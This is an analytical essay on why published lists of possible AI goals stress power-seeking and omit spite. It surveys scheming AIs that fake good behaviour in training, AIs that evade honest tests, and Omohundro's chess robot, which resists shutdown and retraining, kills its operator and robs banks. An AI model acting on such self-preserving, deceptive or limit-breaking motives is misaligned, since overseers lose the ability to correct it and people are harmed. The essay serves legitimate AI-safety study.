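# Why lists of possible AI goals stress power-seeking and leave out hostility

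## What do lists of possible AI goals contain, and where would hostility fit?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers of modern systems train a large neural network, first to predict text and then, by reinforcement learning, to act in ways that score well on a wide range of tasks. Any goals the network has are a by-product of this training, since developers don't write them in directly. When those goals differ from what the developers intended, the system is *misaligned*. Nobody can yet reliably determine a network's goals by examining its internal numbers, so people who want to know what a misaligned AI would pursue have to reason about it. Several of them have published lists of possible goals, referred to here as *goal hypothesis lists*.

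Lists of possible AI goals name power, resources and reward, but they usually leave out a wish to harm others for its own sake, or put it under a heading like "other". Readers who know AI danger mainly from films may expect the opposite, since the hostile machine is the stock villain there. The terms "power-seeking" and "hostile" need to be defined first, because both are loose and a single act can fit both.

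A *terminal goal* is something an agent values for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Money is an instrumental goal for most people but a terminal goal for a miser. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different terminal goals would pursue many of the same instrumental ones, such as resources and self-preservation. It is the main reason so many lists include power. In this literature, a system's "goal" mostly means whatever description best predicts its behavior across situations, which doesn't imply that the system feels any desire.

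### Indifference and spite in one formula

The difference between not caring about others and wishing them ill fits into one line of algebra. Suppose an agent's overall satisfaction $U$ is its own payoff plus some weight times the payoff of another agent:

$$U = u_{\text{own}} + \lambda\, u_{\text{other}}$$

Payoff here means how far an agent gets what it wants. If $\lambda$ is positive, the agent cares about the other. If $\lambda$ is zero, the agent is *indifferent*, meaning it gives no weight to whether the other gets what it wants, though it may still do the other great damage as a side effect. If $\lambda$ is negative, the agent counts the other's loss as a gain, which is called *spite*.

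The formula comes from experimental economics. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, used a version of it to explain why people in laboratory games often refuse to act selfishly. His weight lies between −1 and 1, so no player cares more about the opponent, for good or ill, than about themselves. (He writes the weight as *a* and uses $\lambda$ for something else.) The size of the weight is meaningful only if both payoffs are measured in comparable units. Laboratory games use money, but there is no obvious common unit for two AI systems, or for an AI and a person, so the sign of $\lambda$ is more informative than its exact value.

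Power-seeking belongs inside $u_{\text{own}}$ rather than in $\lambda$. An agent with a weight of zero may want more computing power because it helps the agent get more of whatever its own payoff consists of, or because its payoff consists of power itself. Either way, the formula leaves the agent's attitude to others open, so a power-seeker can be kind, indifferent or spiteful, and a spiteful agent can be unambitious.

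The fullest treatment of spite within AI safety is *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (September 2023), by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk. It defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, "at least under some conditions", and distinguishes a general wish to frustrate others from vengefulness and from spite towards a particular group. *Punitiveness* is spite aimed at those the agent sees as wrongdoers, unlike punishment meant only to deter, which an indifferent agent might also hand out. *Sadism* is a terminal preference for others' suffering, so $u_{\text{other}}$ stands for how the other feels instead of whether it gets its way. *Hostility* is the umbrella term for spite, punitiveness and sadism.

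The phrase "under some conditions" matters in that definition because the weight does not seem to be constant, at least in people. The evidence comes from Levine's analysis of experiments that Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. In the ultimatum game, one player demands a share of $10 and the other accepts or rejects; after a rejection both get nothing. A selfish responder would take any offer above zero, but real responders often refuse low ones. Turning down $3 costs the responder $3 and the proposer $7, so in the formula it makes sense only if $3 + 7\lambda < 0$, that is, if the weight is below about −0.43, which would be a lot of spite. Most proposers demanded no more than $6, and Levine worked out that they would have demanded considerably more if people were that spiteful unconditionally, since proposers came from the same population as responders.

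He fixed this by letting the weight shift with what a player believes about the opponent. A greedy demand signals a spiteful opponent, and even a fairly kind person may then put a negative weight on that opponent's payoff. This looks much like punitiveness. Deterrence cannot easily explain it, because the players met a new opponent every round, so a player who gave up a payoff to teach an opponent a lesson would not benefit from it. Macé and colleagues similarly report that a general preference for imposing large losses on others is rare, while a preference for punishing perceived wrongdoing is widespread.

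### One act under several motives

Suppose an AI agent shares a computing cluster with a rival system and can disable it. Disabling the rival takes effort worth 2 units of payoff, frees computing time worth 5, and reduces the rival's payoff by 10. The agent's own balance is +3, and the formula adds $-10\lambda$ to it. If the agent had no use for the freed time, its own balance would be −2.

| Attitude to the rival | Weight $\lambda$ | Value of disabling it, when the freed time is useful | Value of disabling it, when the freed time is useless |
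|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.5 | −2 | −7 |
| Indifference | 0 | +3 | −2 |
| Mild spite | −0.1 | +4 | −1 |
| Strong spite | −0.5 | +8 | +3 |

When the computing time is useful, three of the four agents disable the rival, and an engineer reading the logs would see the same event each time. Only the strongly spiteful agent still disables the rival once the time is useless.

Motives also differ in what would change the agent's mind. An indifferent power-seeker disables the rival for the computing time, or because the rival might become a competitor later; give it the same resources and the same security some other way and it has no further reason to act. An agent bent on deterrence loses interest if no other system will ever hear about the attack. A punitive agent acts because the rival cheated it, and stops on learning that the rival did no such thing. A sadistic agent would need to believe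 that the rival can suffer, and quiet deletion might not appeal to it much. For an agent with general spite none of this makes any difference. It gives up only when the attack costs too much. (A caring agent might disable the rival too, if the rival were about to hurt somebody else, but that takes a third payoff in the sum.)

### The costly-harm test

We can test for this by offering the agent a chance to harm another at some loss to itself, with nothing else to gain, such as resources, safety, reputation, or teaching the other a lesson. If the agent loses $c$ and does damage $d$, it accepts only when $-c - \lambda d > 0$, or $\lambda < -c/d$. An indifferent agent has a weight $\lambda$ of zero, so it never accepts. In the example, the loss is 2 and the damage is 10, so the mildly spiteful agent held back because its weight was not below the threshold of −0.2. It would have accepted if the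 loss had been small enough. Repeating the test with different losses gives a rough estimate of the weight as well as its sign.

Economists have run this sort of test on people for years. *The pleasure of being nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2009) introduced the joy-of-destruction game, in which two players each receive money and simultaneously decide how much of the other's to destroy. Destruction earns them nothing. When the players had no retaliation to fear, they destroyed money in almost 40% of all decisions. That figure is startling, but it may overstate hostility because destruction was also free. An indifferent player had no reason either way, and some people may have destroyed money out of boredom or curiosity.

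Making people pay to do harm removes that ambiguity. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann 2009), players could pay to reduce the other player's payoff, and some did. In a second condition, chance might wipe out the opponent's money anyway. Destruction rates rose significantly, although players had no new strategic reason to destroy anything. Abbink and Herrmann suggest that blurred responsibility makes nastiness feel less wrong. If so, people in the open version were holding back some hostility, and a subject's refusal to do harm openly doesn't show that they give it a weight of zero.

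The test doesn't work at all in some settings. In a zero-sum game, the other player's payoff is exactly the negative of one's own, so the formula reduces to $U = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{own}}$, and every agent with a weight below 1 makes the same moves. We therefore can't tell from a chess program's decisive win whether it would enjoy beating its opponent.

Relative goals are harder to classify because they blur the definitions. An agent that wants to be ahead of its rival, rather than just to have a lot, has a payoff like its own resources minus the rival's, which is the formula applied to resources with $\lambda$ at −1. Such an agent will give up some of its own computing time to deprive the rival of more. It is spiteful by the costly-harm test, though most people would probably call it ambitious. A desire for dominance is therefore a kind of power-seeking and, where resources are concerned,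 also a kind of spite, so anyone classifying AI goals has to decide where to put it.

Useful retaliation is also hard to tell apart from vengefulness. Macé and colleagues point out that developers will want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour some of the time, since a system that never retaliates is easy to exploit. Telling the two apart requires finding out why the system punished, and in 2023 they listed good tests for this as work still to do.

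### Six hypotheses about one imagined system

The best-known list of hypotheses about AI goals belongs to *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues released in April 2025. They had to decide what the story's AI characters want, and *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) sets out the options. An earlier draft, *What goals will AIs have?*, was posted for public comment that March. Both concern Agent-3, an imagined AI system of 2027. It is a language-model agent with extensive further training by reinforcement learning, and 200,000 copies of it do most of the AI research at the company that built it.

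The first three hypotheses stay close to what the developers wanted. Agent-3 might follow its written specification to the letter, or it might follow what the developers meant where that differs from what they wrote. It might also learn a distorted version of either. For example, if strict honesty keeps lowering its scores, "always be honest" may become a rule that allows convenient half-truths. In the fourth hypothesis, Agent-3 wants reward itself, or a high score on whatever metric the training used.

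The fifth entry covers proxies and instrumentally convergent goals. A *proxy goal* is one that a system learned because it correlated with reward in training, though the developers did not intend it. Kokotajlo illustrates it with an experiment in which researchers trained a tiny network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always placing the cheese somewhere near the top right. When they later moved the cheese, the network went past it and headed for the top right corner. The entry includes convergent goals as a special case. These are usually described as means to other goals, but the entry covers them "as terminal goals". An AI that often benefited from learning things might end up with a drive to learn, and one that often benefited from gathering resources might end up pursuing resources for their own sake.

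An appendix describes how that could happen. Training on long tasks teaches the system that being a good assistant involves acquiring information, accumulating resources and flattering various humans. At first the system reasons each time from the goal of being helpful to these steps. But the reasoning uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually reduces it, and the system comes to want these things for their own sake. This happens to Agent-3's successor in the *AI 2027* story. The mechanism isn't specific to power and could in principle also turn a habit of weakening competitors into a goal, but the examples on the list are curiosity, resources and an aversion to sameness.

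The sixth hypothesis, "other goals", is what Kokotajlo calls the catch-all, and it covers several different possibilities. Agent-3 might reason its way to its own moral outlook, as human philosophers do. There might be an objective morality on which clever minds converge. Training might produce whatever goal is simplest, since almost any goal would motivate a clever system to perform well. Agent-3 might also absorb a role from its training text. Language models learn to imitate many characters before further training fixes one in place, so a future AI's goals could come directly from science fiction and other stereotypes about how powerful AIs behave, unless later reinforcement learning removes the effect.

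Kokotajlo and two co-authors of the scenario, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, then give their credences that each row will "feature prominently" in a true account of what drives Agent-3. Several rows can be true together, so the columns add up to far more than 100%.

| Hypothesis | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
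| Unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else mixture of the above | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted mixture of the above | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The estimates differ widely, with Larsen putting reward-seeking at 5% and Kokotajlo at 50%. But all three people, who had spent months on the question, thought it at least as likely as not that something outside their five named hypotheses would feature prominently. Larsen rated this "other" category as likely as the two mixtures and more likely than any remaining row in the table.

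Hostility could fit into this table in several places without any change to its wording. It could be a proxy, or one of the absorbed roles, given how many fictional AIs hate people. It could also be one half of an if-else mixture, in which a system pursues one goal in some circumstances and another goal in the rest. That would suit the conditional spite that Levine inferred from the ultimatum results, which is harmless until somebody provokes it. But no row, example or aside in the table describes a system whose goal is to hurt others.

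In the list's column of objections, Kokotajlo observes that for most specific "other" goals, it is hard to tell a plausible-seeming story of how an AI would come to have them. That is a reasonable standard for when a goal deserves a row, so whether to include spite depends on whether anyone can tell such a story about it.

The March draft, *What goals will AIs have?*, asked which important considerations it was missing. One reader commented that "defeating others" was a proxy to worry about, since an AI might learn it from zero-sum games against other agents. The reader reasoned that an AI with many goals might still care about people a little, and that the result would then perhaps not be too awful unless one of the goals was actively bad. This amounts to a point about the sign of $\lambda$. The April version asks the same question and has no entry for defeating others.

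### Sorting by training history

An older taxonomy sorts models differently, by how they relate to the process that trains them. It comes from *Scheming AIs* (2023), in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether advanced AIs might behave well in training as a way of getting power later. The report assumes machine learning roughly as it stood in 2023, but its vocabulary is still used. A *training saint* pursues the goal that the reward process specifies. A *misgeneralized non-training-gamer* pursues some other goal that happened to earn reward. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* understands how its training works and wants reward for its own sake, within the stretch of time that training pushes it to care about. A *schemer* also understands its training and aims for reward, but does so to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. In *New report*, the post that introduced the work,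 Carlsmith put the chance of substantial scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods.

Power-seeking is central to Carlsmith's definition of a schemer, but he leaves the schemer's terminal goal open. It could be paperclips, staples, happiness or anything else whose pursuit extends past the end of the episode. He argues that because so many goals would motivate scheming, training has many ways of producing a schemer. A hostile goal, such as the lasting ruin of a rival, would fit the definition as well as paperclips do.

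The complexity of a hostile goal is no great obstacle either. *Scheming AIs* contains a toy calculation for a model that already has a detailed picture of the world. If the model knows $2^{50}$ concepts, around a quadrillion, then specifying an average one as its goal takes at most about 50 bits, which is very little for a network with a trillion parameters. Carlsmith uses this to argue that a complicated goal such as honesty takes up very little extra capacity. The same arithmetic applies to a goal like harming others, but it shows only that a model could easily represent such a goal, not that training would favour it.

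Carlsmith says he builds the classes around power because he is writing about existential risk and is most worried about AIs that try to overthrow humanity or benefit from its overthrow. The schemer's final purpose hardly matters to that concern, since an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that hates people would both fake good behaviour and try to take over. The purpose starts to matter if one asks what the world is like after a takeover, or what a system would do to rivals it cannot beat.

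The report also shows a weakness in the costly-harm test. Carlsmith recommends "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model something it wants in return for bad behaviour. A reward-seeker accepts because it wants only immediate reward. Developers do not know what to offer a schemer, and it may decline in order to wait for a better opportunity. A spiteful schemer would presumably turn down a small, supervised chance to hurt somebody for the same reason. Passing the test is therefore good evidence only about systems that either do not know they are being observed or do not plan beyond the test.

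*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris in December 2025, brought much of this material together. Its principle is that training strengthens patterns inside an AI when they cause behaviour that gets them strengthened. To judge a candidate motive, one places it on a diagram of causes and effects and checks whether pursuing it would lead to its having influence once the AI is in use. Three families of motives do as well as possible on the basic diagram. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, influence, or something else close to what causes selection. *Schemers* want something that follows from having been selected. *Kludges* are patchworks of narrower motives, some of them active only in certain contexts, that jointly produce high-scoring behaviour.

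Mallen and Shlegeris discuss power mainly as something schemers want for the sake of their other goals. They cover power as a goal in its own right only in part of a footnote. They don't mention spite, but their method can account for it. Their example of a schemer's goal is paperclips in the long run. A competent schemer with that goal keeps its influence so that it can get more paperclips, and one that wanted to ruin a rival would have the same reason to keep its influence. A narrower hostility, active only in competitive settings, could be one part of a kludge of motivations if selection rewards it in those settings. They attribute whatever selection does not settle to "implicit priors", which they describe as somewhat of a catch-all and which include the habits a model keeps from imitating human text.

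*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, adds that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. The disabled rival is a small example of this. The follow-up also acknowledges an important gap in the model, which leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. Reflection might end a grudge or turn it into a principle, and the model doesn't predict which.

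### Where the claim of omission is too strong

Some writers on AI risk have named hostility, or come very close. One example is the work by Macé and colleagues, which appeared a year and a half before the first draft of the *AI 2027* list. Another is the list in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026 by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He doubts that training must lead to power-seeking and describes other ways a powerful AI could turn destructive. It might absorb rebellion from science fiction, decide that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals, or conclude that it is inside a video game whose object is to defeat all other players. It might also develop a personality that we would call psychotic, paranoid or violent in a human. Amodei remarks that "none of these are power-seeking, exactly", but he allows that power-seeking could itself be a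 character trait, as with people who enjoy being evil masterminds more than whatever their plots are meant to achieve.

These examples are hard to classify using the formula. An AI that kills people on behalf of animals could be punishing them, or it could simply put a large positive weight on animals. The video-game player is in a zero-sum contest, so its behavior doesn't reveal the weight it puts on its opponent. The violent personality is nearest to spite, but Amodei does not say whether such an AI would want harm for its own sake or only cause it. His list includes violence but not a terminal preference for harm, though it is still much closer to hostility than anything in the other three lists.

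| List | How it sorts goals | Names power-seeking? | Names spite? | Has a catch-all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2023 | By relation to training | Yes, as the mark of a schemer | Not among the classes | In effect: models that missed the specified goal and do not game their training |
| Kokotajlo, March and April 2025 | By source of the goal | Yes, in a shared entry with proxies | No | Yes, "other goals" |
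| *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, December 2025 | By causal link to selection | Yes, under schemers and in a footnote | No | Partly, "implicit priors" |
| Amodei, January 2026 | By example | Yes | Nearly: violent personalities, defeating all others | Yes, he argues that no specific story is needed |

The first three lists sort goals by where they come from or by what they do for a system in training, not by attitude to others. Kindness therefore has no entry either, except where developers asked for it. So hostility is missing partly because of how the lists are organized. That can't be the whole explanation, because resources and power also cut across the lists' categories, yet they still appear.

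Power-seeking's place on the *AI 2027* list is also not quite as secure as it seems, because the list groups convergent goals, such as acquiring resources, with proxies, such as high score counters. The three authors' credences of 50, 80 and 50% cover both kinds of goal, so readers can't tell how likely they thought power-seeking was. One commenter found the grouping unnatural. Another posted a review of the March draft by OpenAI's model o1-pro, which flagged that the draft had no separate hypothesis for power-seeking or self-preservation.

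The newest accounts may make lists of goals seem outdated. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns from text to simulate many characters, or *personas*, each a bundle of correlated traits, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. On that view, spite would not need its own entry in a list of goals, because it would come as part of a character, along with the traits that tend to accompany it in human writing. Mallen and Shlegeris's model is about selection, but they give a similar explanation for their one openly hateful example, the "MechaHitler" persona of xAI's chatbot Grok. They attribute it to ideas spreading through what an AI reads and remembers.

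On the *AI 2027* list, absorbed characters belong under "other". Larsen gives that row 90%, which is consistent with thinking spite very unlikely or more likely than not. Nothing in either version of the document narrows that range.

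## How did indifference and power-seeking become the standard account of AI danger?

In the standard account of AI danger, a powerful AI is indifferent to people and gathers power because power helps with almost any goal. Three writers developed this account between 2003 and 2014, years before anyone published the goal lists: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist. Each was trying to correct a mistake, often that of picturing the machine as a kind of person, so hatred was one of the first motives they discarded.

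### Paperclips and atoms

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote about *superintelligence*, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thought people misunderstood the prospect largely because they imagined such a system as humanlike, as in the usual story of a robot that resents its servitude and rebels. He granted that humans are rarely willing slaves, but he saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to revolt. He thought it just as possible that a superintelligence would have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it.

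The paperclip maximizer began as half of a point about how strange artificial motives could be, and the other half was reassuring. It becomes a danger later in the paper, when Bostrom asks how creating a superintelligence could go wrong. Its makers might build it to serve only themselves. Or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing its goals, and the machine, without any hostility toward people, would turn the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

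Bostrom's remedy was to give the system a friendly top goal, which he expected it to keep because an agent judges possible changes to itself by its current goals. Somebody who cares about you, for example, won't choose to become a person who wants to hurt you. Similarly, the paperclip maximizer has no reason to start hating people, because hating them would not get it more paperclips. Bostrom added that this reasoning applies to a system with a clearly identified top goal, and that humans, with their competing drives, may not have one.

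Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* appeared in 2008, in a volume that Bostrom co-edited, but a draft was circulating two years earlier. In that draft, Yudkowsky (2006) criticizes how films portray AI villains, using the example of Agent Smith, the supposedly artificial intelligence in *The Matrix*. Smith is calm and expressionless until he interrogates a human prisoner, when he vents his disgust with humanity and his face shows the expression that humans everywhere use for disgust.

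Yudkowsky did not think that knowing better would protect anyone from this habit. He cites a 1996 study by Barrett and Keil, who told people stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, with sensors and effectors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. People who retold the stories still tended to treat Uncomp as if it were in one place and did one thing at a time. (Other subjects did the same with God, and more strongly.)

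He also warned against inferring what a superintelligence would do from what it could do, which he called the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake." One of his examples is the claim that an AI could wipe out humanity and therefore will. To argue that AI is dangerous without committing this fallacy, he had to show how people could die without assuming that the AI wanted them dead.

His solution was to talk about *optimization processes*, systems that steer the world towards a narrow target. One is natural selection, which Yudkowsky says "isn't friendly, nor does it hate you, nor will it leave you alone". An AI that mastered molecular nanotechnology, building things atom by atom, could rearrange the whole solar system to suit its target. It wouldn't need the marching robot armies of fiction, but everyone would die unless it specifically took account of the effect on living things. In the chapter's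 most famous sentence, Yudkowsky writes that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

When Yudkowsky announced the draft chapter, he called it the new standard introduction to "Friendly AI", his name for AI with deliberately chosen, benevolent motives. He asked people to replace links to his 2001 work *Creating Friendly AI*, which had discussed retaliation, with links to the chapter. Newcomers who followed the new links reached the chapter containing the sentence about atoms, which may have helped that sentence spread.

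### Omohundro's chess robot

In March 2008, Omohundro gave a ten-minute talk to people who build AI at a workshop in Memphis. Another speaker, Ron Arkin, had discussed the ethics of military robots and joked that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could do harm, according to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He was attacking the belief that a machine with a harmless goal must be harmless. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls people standing up in his lectures, red in the face, to dispute logic that his nine-year-old nephew could follow.

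Omohundro (2013) gives the most explicit version of the example in *Rational agents have universal drives*. The steps below are his, but the numbers in the second step are invented.

1. The robot's *utility function*, the rule by which it scores outcomes, counts chess games won against good players and nothing else.
2. An unplugged robot wins no games. Suppose the robot expects 10,000 more wins if it keeps running, and resistance has one chance in ten of working. Resisting is then worth 1,000 expected wins and giving in is worth none, so the robot resists.
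3. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has reason to stop the roboticist permanently. The utility function puts no negative weight on murder, so nothing in the sum counts against killing.
4. If someone changed the robot's goal to include checkers, it would play less chess, so it resists that too. It may also spread copies of itself around, because a single accident could destroy a single machine.
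5. More computing power would improve its game, and money would buy chess books and tutors. It therefore has reason to break into computers and rob banks.

Omohundro called such tendencies *drives*, meaning that a system will act on them unless something in its goals explicitly counteracts them. He compared the robot to a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess. Such a person doesn't care whom he hurts, which is different from wanting to hurt people. In the formula for $U$ given earlier, every step follows from $u_{\text{own}}$ alone, with $\lambda$ at zero. The goal is competitive, since somebody has to lose each game, but none of the danger Omohundro describes comes from that. The victims are the roboticist and the banks, and the robot needs its opponents.

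The Memphis talk does mention a spiteful motive, but only briefly and as an exception. Omohundro argued that a rational system will normally protect its utility function from change, then listed three odd cases in which it would not. He credited one of them to Carl Shulman, another early writer on AI risk. In a conflict, an agent may gain by changing its utility function to value retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then letting its opponents see the change. An opponent who knows that the agent will now enjoy revenge has good reason to leave it alone. An agent that began with a weight of zero would then have given itself, for entirely selfish reasons, a negative weight towards anyone who attacks it.

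Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, also questioned how far the drives lead to violence. He argues that they threaten people less when an AI is unsure of winning, because the danger depends on how conflict compares with cooperation. The robot above had nothing to gain by giving in. If the roboticist reliably promised it another 2,000 wins in return for shutting down quietly afterwards, resisting with a one-in-ten chance of success would be the worse choice, and would remain so until that chance rose above one in five. A robot bent on revenge would be harder to persuade with such an offer, but Shulman was writing about what he called "human-indifferent preferences".

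### How two theses turned the examples into a general argument

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, went beyond single examples like the chess robot and proposed two theses meant to cover nearly all possible machines and their goals. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal (his term for a terminal goal) can be. This was his answer to people who expect a very intelligent machine to work out for itself what is right. He argued that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a system could be excellent at prediction and planning yet lack the ability to grasp those facts.

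Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue an intermediate goal if it helps achieve many different final goals. He discussed survival and the preservation of one's goals at length. Bostrom credited Omohundro with the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He pointed out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

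Taken literally, the orthogonality thesis allows for a cruel superintelligence as much as for one that makes paperclips. But Bostrom's examples are all AIs with indifferent goals, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating digits of pi. He lists motives that evolution might give an intelligent social alien, as it gave us, including in-group loyalty and resentment of free-riders. This resentment is close to what this report calls punitiveness. He writes that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things, even slightly, but the paper gives no estimate of how likely it is that one would.

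Convergence mattered so much because of what Bostrom thought people could know in advance. He describes several ways of predicting what a superintelligence will want. If its designers are competent, it will want what they gave it. If somebody makes it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. And where neither of these applies, there are the instrumental reasons that hold for almost any goal, which may allow some predictions "even if we know virtually nothing" about the final goals themselves. Forecasting hatred requires knowing something about the final goal, whereas forecasting a grab for resources seemed to require almost nothing. In 2012 nobody knew how future AIs would work, so the forecast that demanded least was the natural one to lean on. (Bostrom's route through inheritance concerned brain scans. Training on human text came later and fits none of his categories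 neatly.)

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses to a much wider public and drew a much stronger conclusion from them, that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Two years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which part of the case he denied. Yudkowsky had earlier written that an AI does not hate you but can use your atoms for something else, and he now used a similar line to define instrumental convergence. As Caplan (2016) quotes it, the term means that "an AI doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you". Caplan readily agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but he found some of the other premises too full of jargon to judge.

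### What the theorems on power-seeking prove

Omohundro and Bostrom had argued for convergence largely from examples and common sense about what is useful. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published a formal treatment in 2015, but most of the later theorems build on a model from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021), by Alexander Turner and four colleagues. The model is a *Markov decision process*, a simplified world made up of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward for being in each state. A discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. An *optimal policy* is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

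They define the power of a state as roughly how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over the goals it might have:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the discounted total reward the best policy earns from state $s$ onwards, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because power concerns only what the agent can still bring about. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

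Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. They then ask how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice. In their small example, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right. The left room has one state where the agent can stay forever, and the right room has two. If shutdown has the highest reward, the agent shuts down, but if that reward is swapped with the reward for one of those two states in the right room, the agent goes there and stays.

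The main theorem is that if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures open from another, then at least as many shufflings of a reward function give the first state more power than the second as give it less. A companion result, with some further conditions, extends this to which move is optimal. So if the agent cares about its long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function. In an appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raise this to three-quarters for the same example, because there are four places to settle, counting shutdown, and a random shuffle makes shutdown the best only a quarter of the time. That share shrinks with more options, and they suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make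 it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

These results don't depend on any assumption about malice or psychology. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner writes that the tendencies arise from symmetries in the environment, "not from anthropomorphism". But the 2021 theorems do assume a world with finitely many states and agents that act perfectly. They also count every shuffling equally, though no training process produces goals that way. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from the proofs to conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but the theorems don't prove this. The thesis later extends the theory from perfect agents to ones that learn.

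For any reward function that scores a rival's ruin above the rival's success, swapping the two scores gives another function in the same shuffled set that favours the rival's success. The functions that favour ruin and those that favour success are therefore exactly equal in number, so a count that treats all shufflings alike can't show whether hostility is rare.

### Objections and replies

In June 2026, the philosopher David Thorstad published *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a long criticism in which he separates claims that the literature tends to treat as one. Power might help with many goals without many agents pursuing it, and agents might pursue some power without pursuing so much that humanity permanently loses control. The case for catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that agents would pursue that much power. Thorstad writes that money would help him with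 many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

Omohundro would presumably reply that the chess robot has no such scruples, and that he always said a drive operates *unless* something counteracts it. The dispute then becomes whether real systems will have scruples, and Thorstad thinks the evidence from language models is fairly encouraging. He told GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith's schemer would give the same answer. The model clearly understands what people would object to, but the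 orthogonality thesis is about whether a system that understands this would also care.

Thorstad's best objection to the theorems is a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In one state it might count to ten sheep, and in another to eleven. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. So either developers can keep an AI safely occupied by telling it about Dreamland, or a clever agent will notice that the states there are all much the same. In the second case, the number of options is a poor guide to what agents want. Thorstad has some sympathy with that second answer, and a defender of convergence should probably accept it. Money and computing power are useful to the chess robot because they help it play chess, regardless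 of how many states there are. But this defense relies on Omohundro's informal reasoning, so the theorems add less support for convergence than they seemed to.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffled goals tell us much about the goals that come out of training. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky to avoid being one, because his upbringing wasn't a random draw between the two. An AI's training isn't a random draw either, and the 2021 model leaves learning out. This objection is correct as far as it goes, but it rules out reassuring counting arguments as well as alarming ones. If we can't assume that goals arrive at random, whether training produces care, indifference or something worse depends on the details of training.

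In *Instrumental divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, uses standard decision theory to study how an imaginary superintelligent agent would tend to act if its desires were selected at random. He finds that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources. The biases he does find can conflict, because plans that open up more options also tend to be less predictable, and Gallow says he has no idea which would prevail in a given case. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering humanity might even reduce the agent's options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

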